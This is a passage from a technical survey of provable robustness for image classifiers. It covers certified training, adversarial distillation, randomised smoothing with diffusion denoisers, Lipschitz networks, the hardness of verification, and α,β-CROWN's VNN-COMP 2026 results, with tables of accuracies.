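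The apparent tie at 8/255 comes from a weak baseline. In the AD-CERT experiments, a PGD-trained network with the same architecture scored 42.55% under AutoAttack after 30 epochs, while one trained on CTBench's much longer schedule scored 35.93%, probably because of robust overfitting. EDAC scored 42.48%. Adversarial training therefore leads by about six points under attack, in addition to its large advantage on clean images. Mao and colleagues also used slightly different attacks, running AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and PGD with a branch-and-bound attack on the others.

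The gap is far wider when adversarial training has more resources. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, from Bartoldson and colleagues, is about twice as accurate under attack at 8/255 as any of the certified-training networks. But it is a far larger residual network trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the training objective.

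Certified training has had little success on larger images. De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 57.70% accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 4/255. Their own best certified accuracy was 13.30% at 1/255, with 22.73% clean accuracy, on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Each row of the CTBench table describes one setting of a method, chosen mainly for certified accuracy. Another setting might give up a little certified accuracy for much better clean accuracy, so comparing methods by single settings can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts. A setting belongs to a method's Pareto front if no other setting improves one of the two accuracies without reducing the other.

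They tuned nearly all hyperparameters together, including the learning rate, the schedule, the mixing weights, and the ε and attack used in training. They ran an automated search over 300 settings per method and benchmark, using verifiers that need little compute to estimate certified accuracy, then checked selected settings from the Pareto front with a full verifier. For their results, the table below uses the settings they chose for comparison with CTBench. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy, and the Tiny ImageNet results use ε = 1/255.

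| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | CTBench | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | CTBench | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
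| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Tuning alone added 11.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy to SABR on Tiny ImageNet, even though CTBench had already tuned it once. IBP and CROWN-IBP improved partly because training shifted gradually from the clean loss to the certified loss, a step later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. On Tiny ImageNet, and to a lesser extent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR is the better choice for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front and the differences are modest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled.

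These figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing settings on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, every front at 2/255 was worse, and so was almost every one at 8/255. Some of the drop may have come from having fewer images to train on. They also trained each setting only once during the search, which favours lucky runs. Three repeated runs per setting had standard deviations of up to half a point, so the tiny differences at 8/255 mean little.

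The study also found that reducing the verification time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Adversarial distillation

AD-CERT keeps the structure of MTL-IBP but changes the adversarial part. The developer first trains a teacher network with ordinary adversarial training. A student with the same architecture then minimises

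(1 − α) · KL( p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x_adv) ) + α · L_IBP

The student learns to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. Apart from a constant, the loss is the same as in adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

The student has a finite target, unlike a network trained on the correct label alone. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and a wrong class 0.1, the student's ideal margin between those two logits is ln 7, or about 1.9. With only the correct label, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows. Very large margins may require large weights, which also widen the IBP limits, so a finite target could make the two parts of the loss easier to minimize together.

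On CIFAR-10, the student reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 28.19%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents these as the best certified results for ReLU networks, but distillation hasn't clearly beaten a well-tuned older method. The retuned MTL-IBP network from Kaulen and colleagues has 30.67% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT is about half a point ahead of their MTL-IBP networks in certified accuracy and about half a point behind in clean accuracy.

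In a controlled test at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher than that of CC-DIST, another distillation method. CC-DIST makes the student copy the teacher's internal features. Both methods used the same teacher and the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST scored 59.80% in this test but 64.60% in its original paper, so most of the 5.4-point gap probably comes from the teacher and the settings.

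The teacher's robustness seems to explain only part of the benefit. At 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.85% of images with an adversarially trained teacher and 35.37% with a teacher trained without attacks. A method without a teacher, which averages the adversarial and IBP margins, certified 34.80%. The teacher trained without attacks therefore gave over half of the gain over this method, which suggests that softer labels help in themselves. The student also loses much of the teacher's accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 73.55% for the teacher and 53.69% for the student, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.99% for the teacher and 36.69% for the student.

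### Attacks inside certified training

None of the certified training methods in CTBench or the two 2026 studies uses a learned attacker. IBP and CROWN-IBP run no attack during training, and the methods that combine attacks with bounds use PGD or a single gradient step. AD-CERT's second network supplies labels, while PGD produces the perturbations. The search by Kaulen and colleagues comes closest to a learned attack strategy. It set values for the same three PGD parameters as LAS-AT, but once per training run instead of for each image.

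Some evidence suggests that a stronger attacker would bring only a small gain. Mao and colleagues found that certified training leaves fewer ReLUs that switch on or off near an image than adversarial training does, so the loss is smoother and easier to search. They note that single-step attacks work about as well as stronger ones in this setting. Results from De Palma and colleagues also suggest that a better estimate of the worst-case loss does not necessarily produce a better network. However, the attack settings had a large effect on SABR in the search by Kaulen and colleagues, so the choice of attack can still matter.

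Adapting the difficulty of training to each image may be more promising. Mao and colleagues trained MNIST networks with six certified methods at ε = 0.3 and found 452 test images that none of the methods could certify. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost none. Some images therefore seem hard for every method, and Mao and colleagues suggest a curriculum that accounts for this difficulty.

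A learned attacker would also be safer to try in certified training than in adversarial training. If it produced poor perturbations, the network might become less accurate or harder to certify, but the certified accuracy would still be correct, because the verifier doesn't rely on the attacker.

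## Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks

The bounds used in certified training become too loose on large networks. Randomised smoothing certifies the network's majority vote on noisy copies of an image, without analysing the network itself. Lipschitz networks are designed to limit how much each layer's output can change when its input changes. Both methods usually certify an ℓ2 ball, which contains all inputs within a given straight-line distance of the original.

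### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds normally distributed noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c )

Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to prove a guarantee for such a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest one that the vote shares alone can support. If the winning class has a share of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, then g returns the same class for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

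R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Treating all the other classes as one gives p_B = 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a vote share of 0.9, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. Changing each value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most r changes the image by at most r√3072 in ℓ2, so this certificate also covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255.

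The two-class formula cannot certify a positive radius when the winning class's share is 1/2 or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the general formula still can. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.45 for the winning class and 0.15 for the runner-up, the general formula gives a radius of 0.23.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose there are two classes, and f classifies a share p of the noisy copies of x correctly. An attacker moves the image by δ. The theorem has to hold for every f with this share, so it is enough to prove it for the f that does worst at x + δ.

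That classifier may err on only a share 1 − p of the noise around x, so it should place its errors where they matter most after the move. These are the points furthest in the direction of δ, because they are the ones that become most likely relative to before. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the correct class has a share of

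Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, moving the image by 0.4 can reduce the share from 0.90 to 0.68 at worst, and moving it by 0.64 can produce a tie.

The proof makes no assumption about f, which can be a network of any size and architecture. The radius can't be larger without further information, because the linear classifier has the same vote shares at x and fails just beyond R. A real network may be robust well beyond its certified radius.

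### Sampling and its cost

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then another 100,000 to count how many the network assigns to that class. From the count it calculates a lower confidence limit for p_A, the true share of that class. The limit exceeds p_A with probability at most α = 0.001. If the limit is above 1/2, the procedure returns the corresponding radius, and otherwise it abstains. If the network assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to that class, the limit is about 0.897, which reduces the radius in the example only from 0.64 to 0.63.

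Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise that limit only to about 4.35σ. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one GPU, so the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours.

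Prediction needs far fewer samples than certification. With 100 noisy copies, classifying an ImageNet photograph took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The theorem applies to the exact vote, so an attacker inside the certified radius may still make the sampled classifier abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

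### SmoothAdv

A base classifier that has never seen noisy images votes badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. If F(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the attack searches an ℓ2 ball for the image x′ that maximises

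−ln( average over η of F(x′ + η) )

Averaging the losses instead of the probabilities gives a poor attack. Suppose there are two classes and two noise samples. One permitted change to the input gives the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, and another gives it 0.4 and 0.4. The average loss is 1.50 for the first change and 0.92 for the second, so an attack that maximises the average loss picks the first. But the average probability for the first change is 0.52, so the smoothed prediction is still correct. SmoothAdv picks the second change, where the average probability is 0.40 and the smoothed prediction is wrong.

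The attack runs PGD or a similar method and estimates each gradient by averaging over one to eight noisy copies of the image, with the same noise at every step. Attackers use the same averaging against randomised defences. The base classifier then trains on noisy copies of the adversarial image. With ten steps and eight copies, the attack takes 80 gradient computations per image.

Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. The relative gains were greater at larger radii, with accuracy rising from 22% to 38% at 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0 on ImageNet. They used the same architectures and certification procedure as Cohen and colleagues, but picked the best network for each radius from a large grid of settings, so tuning may explain some of the improvement. Ordinary adversarial training of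 the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, which suggests that it helps to attack the smoothed classifier instead.

SmoothAdv is the clearest example of adversarial training and proof working together. Training against the attack produces a network whose votes have larger margins. The proof comes from the vote count, not the attack, so a weak attack can't make a certificate false. The same is true in certified training.

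### Denoising with a diffusion model

Another way to get a good vote is to remove the noise before classifying. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a diffusion model and an image classifier that were both already available. A diffusion model learns to denoise images of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls as the noise increases. To match smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, one multiplies the noisy image by √α, with α chosen so that σ² = (1 − α)/α. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier f, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies unchanged.

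The denoiser runs only once per noisy copy. When a diffusion model generates an image, it runs hundreds of times and adds fresh noise at each step, which leads it to add details that may belong to another class. A single run gives a blurrier image that the classifier labels correctly more often. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still but needs 35 runs per copy.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the method certified at each ℓ2 radius, with 10,000 noisy copies per photograph.

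| Noise level | Unaltered images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Best earlier method at each radius | – | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

The improvement at a radius of 0.5 is 14 points. Carlini and colleagues write that their method beats earlier smoothed classifiers at radii up to 2, but their table shows a lead only at 0.5 and 1.0. At 3.0 it is ten points behind, probably because a denoiser has to reconstruct more of the image when the noise is strong.

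The CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern. All rows below use the best of the same three noise levels at each radius.

| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| SmoothAdv, extra data | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

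SmoothAdv still leads at radii of 0.75 and 1.0, so denoising hasn't made adversarial training redundant. The classifier in the last two rows also benefited from pretraining on a much larger image collection. The method also requires computation at test time. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 GPU, so 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes.

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined diffusion denoising with smoothed classifiers that had already been trained for robustness. It reports raising the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. Carlini and colleagues put the earlier figure at 39.8%, but the gain is large either way.

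### Choosing the noise and scoring the result

Each row of the ImageNet table is a different classifier. No single one achieves both 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 29.5% at 2.0, because the first figure requires σ = 0.25 and the second σ = 1.0. To avoid this trade-off, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a second network to pick a noise level for each image. The theorem assumes the same σ for the original and altered images, so such a method also needs a proof that an attacker can't change the choice of σ.

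Many papers summarise a classifier's certified radii by their average, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and no noise changes its answer. With 100,000 samples and σ = 10, its certified radius on the cats is about 38, so its average over all images is 3.8, far above what any useful classifier achieves.

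The score also rewards improvement on easy images. At σ = 0.5, raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.38 to the radius. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes an uncertifiable image certifiable, adds only 0.13. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods had improved the score while consistently making networks less robust on hard images. They then achieved a record score on CIFAR-10 with strategies such as discarding hard training images. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares, which doesn't depend on the number of samples in the way the score does.

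Some recent methods reduce the computation needed for sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network and reports certification almost ten times as fast. It also reports much higher certified accuracy against ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10. As the radius grows from 0.5 to 3.0, the reported accuracy falls from 84.3% to 76.1%, compared with a fall from 69.8% to 29.2% for the best earlier method. Such a small decline calls for caution, because a deep network isn't linear over the range of the noise, and these figures are proofs only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

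### Limits from the number of pixels

Covering the usual ℓ∞ limits with an ℓ2 certificate requires a large radius. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires 99.975% of the noisy copies to agree. SmoothAdv certified 24% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, compared with about 35% for networks trained with IBP at 8/255. Smoothing does better at 2/255, where Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% with 86.2% clean accuracy, compared with 65% certified for the best certified-training networks, although some of the networks they chose from used extra training data. On ImageNet, the benchmark limit of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table.

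Choosing a different noise distribution doesn't solve this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier, its variance in almost every pixel must grow in proportion to dε², where d is the number of pixel values. In large enough images, this much noise hides the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that ordinary Gaussian noise already scales with d about as well as any noise can.

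However, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images may tolerate more noise. Enlarging a 56 by 56 photograph to 224 by 224 turns each original pixel into 16. Averaging those 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the certified ℓ2 radius can both be four times as large. Since √d also grows fourfold, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The limit is therefore most restrictive when the additional pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs.

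Others have changed the method. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state that the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius also falls, in proportion to 1/√d. They split each image into two smaller ones and smooth them separately, which raises that limit by a factor of 2.8 when the halves are equal. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a method that also measures the vote under a second kind of noise and can certify ℓ2 radii that grow with √d. Cohen and colleagues' optimality result still holds, because it assumes that only the vote shares under one kind of noise are known.

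### Learned perturbation sets

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a generative model on pairs of original and altered images to learn changes such as fog, blur or different lighting, which no ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball describes. The model defines the perturbation set, whereas attacker networks search an existing one.

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its decoder receives the original image x and a list of numbers u, called the latent code, and outputs an altered image D(u, x). The learned perturbation set contains every image that the decoder can produce from a code of length at most ε:

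S(x) = { D(u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }

Because the codes form an ordinary ℓ2 ball, the usual methods work on them. Adversarial training runs PGD on the code u instead of the pixels. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to u, decodes each noisy code into an altered image, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels.

The theorem then proves that, for a given clean image and a fixed decoder, the majority vote stays the same when the centre of the noise moves by less than R in the space of codes. As before, there is a small chance of sampling error. The proof covers only the majority vote, so the base network may still misclassify a particular foggy image inside the radius. The proof also requires the clean image x, which the decoder needs. Someone who submits a photograph taken in fog has neither the clean version nor the latent code, so the certificate doesn't directly cover the prediction on that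 photograph.

Whether the certificate applies to real fog depends on the learned model. Wong and Kolter prove that if training fits a pair of images well enough, some code within a stated length reproduces the altered image to within a stated error. A good fit in training doesn't guarantee a good fit on new photographs, so the error there has to be measured. On CIFAR-10 test images with 12 kinds of corruption, the mean squared error was 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is 0.07, or 18 levels out of 255, which exceeds the usual ℓ∞ limit. The certificate doesn't cover this gap between the decoded image and the real one. The set may also contain images that no real corruption would produce.

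Wong and Kolter tested radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which include the shortest 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes for real corruptions. The best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at 3.9, and all of them had 0% at 10.2. The adversarially trained classifier had an accuracy under PGD of 66.1% at 3.9 and 55.6% at 10.2, compared with 37.2% and 17.8% for training on the corrupted images alone. Milder corruptions have shorter codes, so the radius of 3.9 largely covers defocus blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog and snow.

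The same method learned lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lights, for the task of labelling the material at every pixel. At the radius that covers half of the real lighting changes, smoothing certified 12.4% of pixels, while an adversarially trained network still labelled 39.4% correctly under attack.

### Lipschitz networks

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than Lr. If a network's list of class scores has this property, a margin in the scores becomes a radius in the input. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the certified ℓ2 radius is

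R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 appears because the worst movement lowers one score and raises the other. With L = 1 and scores of 1.2 and 0.3, the radius is 0.9/√2, or 0.64, the same as in the smoothing example. But this certificate needs only one pass through the network and has no sampling error.

Smoothing works on a similar principle to Lipschitz networks, which are built to limit how sensitive their output is to changes in the image. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share is a Lipschitz function of the image, with constant 1/σ, so adding noise limits the sensitivity of any network.

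It is hard to find a tight upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With 20 layers of constant 2, the product exceeds a million, and the certified radii are too small to be useful.

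Developers therefore give every layer a constant of 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching or shrinking it. These constraints make it harder to fit the training data. The standard attention layers in most transformers also lack a simple bound on their constant. *LipShiFT* (2025) is one attempt at a transformer-based design with a controlled constant.

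Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) made such networks much larger in *LipNeXt*. Their training method multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a correction, so the matrix stays orthogonal apart from rounding errors, which the method removes after every epoch. They also replaced convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions. They prove that, for a single channel on an image whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign. Averaging neighbouring pixels, for example, doesn't preserve distances because it erases a pattern of alternating +1 and −1.

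Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger helped little. LipNeXt has between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues report that accuracy was still rising with size. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, it improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8%.

On small images, smoothing still certifies more than Lipschitz networks do. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its network, BRONet-L. The network certifies 70.6% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255 (about 0.42). The fine-tuned diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5, but it uses 100,000 noisy copies per image and a classifier pretrained on far more data.

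BRONet-L also shows how much a certificate for one perturbation set can understate robustness to another. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 it kept 68.8% accuracy, more than the certified-training networks in the same comparison. Certifying robustness to these perturbations through its ℓ2 certificate would require a radius of 111/255, where its certified accuracy is at most 42.5%. Networks trained with interval bounds for 2/255 reached over 62% certified accuracy. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, BRONet-L kept only 21.0% accuracy, compared with about 35% for networks trained for that perturbation size.

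## Why robustness is hard to prove

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof of robustness. It can fail on an image because an adversarial example exists, or because the proof would take too long to find. Certified accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so a network with 60% certified accuracy may be robust on 60% of images or on considerably more. Even when the verifier finds a proof, it may not hold for the program that runs the network, because that program rounds its numbers.

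### The decision problem

For a single image, the verifier has to decide whether the ball contains an input on which some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed adversarial example is a quick way to check it. But a method that always found one quickly when one exists could also be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

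One of these problems is 3-SAT, which concerns logical formulas made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. To show that verification is at least as hard, one can turn any such formula into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only when x₂ is 1 and the other two are 0, so the term

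ReLU( x₂ − x₁ − x₃ )

is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The attacker may also choose fractions, so the network adds another term for each variable:

x − ReLU( 2x − 1 )

This equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Let F be the sum of all these terms, and let the classifier be correct when F − 0.5 is positive. Every variable is 0.5 in the clean input, and ε is 0.5, so each variable can take any value from 0 to 1.

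If the formula has a solution, F is 0 at that solution, which is an adversarial example. If it has no solution, F is at least 1 everywhere in the ball, because rounding every variable to 0 or 1 leaves some clause unsatisfied, and restoring the original values lowers that clause's term by no more than the fraction terms add. The classifier is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

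The construction also rules out a fast approximation. The lowest score is either −0.5 or at least 0.5, so a method that always estimated it with an error below 0.5 would solve 3-SAT too. Multiplying the score by 1,000 widens the gap to 1,000, so allowing a larger fixed error doesn't make the problem easier.

Proving robustness may also be harder than refuting it because a proof may have to be long. An adversarial example, which refutes robustness, is short and easy to check. But if NP differs from co-NP, as is widely believed, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness.

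But these results concern the hardest networks to verify, and a developer can choose which network to train. If no ReLU switches on or off within the ball, the network is linear there, and its lowest score is as easy to find as that of the linear classifier at the start. Certified training produces networks in which fewer ReLUs switch, so they can be far easier to verify than the worst case.

### Branch and bound

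Exact verifiers usually rely on branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The unit is linear in each case, which allows tighter bounds. The verifier discards each case whose bound is positive and splits the others again, until no cases remain or it finds an adversarial example.

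In the earlier example, the score is 0.5 + h₁ − h₂, where both hidden units equal ReLU(x) and x lies between −1 and 1. The score is always 0.5, but interval bounds give a lower bound of −0.5 and the best linear bounds give 0, so neither proves that the score is positive. After a split at x = 0, both units equal x in one case and 0 in the other. Linear bounds then give exactly 0.5 in each case. Interval bounds would still fail when x is positive, because they bound each unit separately.

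The number of cases can double with every unstable unit. Thirty units give up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion, which would take 12 days at a millisecond each. Forty units would take 35 years. In practice, a verifier usually discards most cases after a few splits, because a case with a positive bound doesn't need to be split further.

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids many splits by treating ReLUs as constraints. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. During the search, Reluplex lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input, then corrects the mismatch later or splits on the unit if necessary. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

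### α,β-CROWN

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with the linear bounds of CROWN. α stands for the slopes of the lower lines for the unstable ReLUs, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. In the example with two identical units, moving the slope from 0 to 0.5 raises the bound on the score from −0.5 to 0. β stands for further adjustable numbers that add the conditions from each split, such as "this unit's input is at least zero", to the calculation.

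The verifier also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values, and it uses GPUs to bound many cases at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description by the verifier's developers of a newer step that removes the parts of a case already proved safe. The developers report that this step cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

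### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. The 2026 results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The networks in the main track ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the time limits ranged from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes.

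α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on seven of the 24 sets of instances.

| Instances | Parameters | Average limit, seconds | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
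| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cases from certified training | – | 360 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The overall share of instances solved depends on which ones the organisers include. The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the total, and without them α,β-CROWN solved 91%. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The verifier solved every instance for the largest network, although some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. For transformers less than a thousandth of that size, it left more than a third of the instances undecided. The transformer instances are hard partly because the people who proposed them had removed any that a simple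 attack or simple linear bounds could settle.

The ACAS Xu results show how much verifiers have improved. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 instances within 116 seconds each. These networks have only five inputs, which helps because a verifier can split the range of an input instead of splitting ReLUs. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² cases.

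SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much branching adds. It runs PGD, then tries linear bounds, and stops without branching if neither gives an answer. It solved 46% of the instances and proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

The hard cases in the last row come from six networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP, the mixture of adversarial and interval losses. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives percentages of test images. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy if the verifier refuted all the other images correctly.

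| Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
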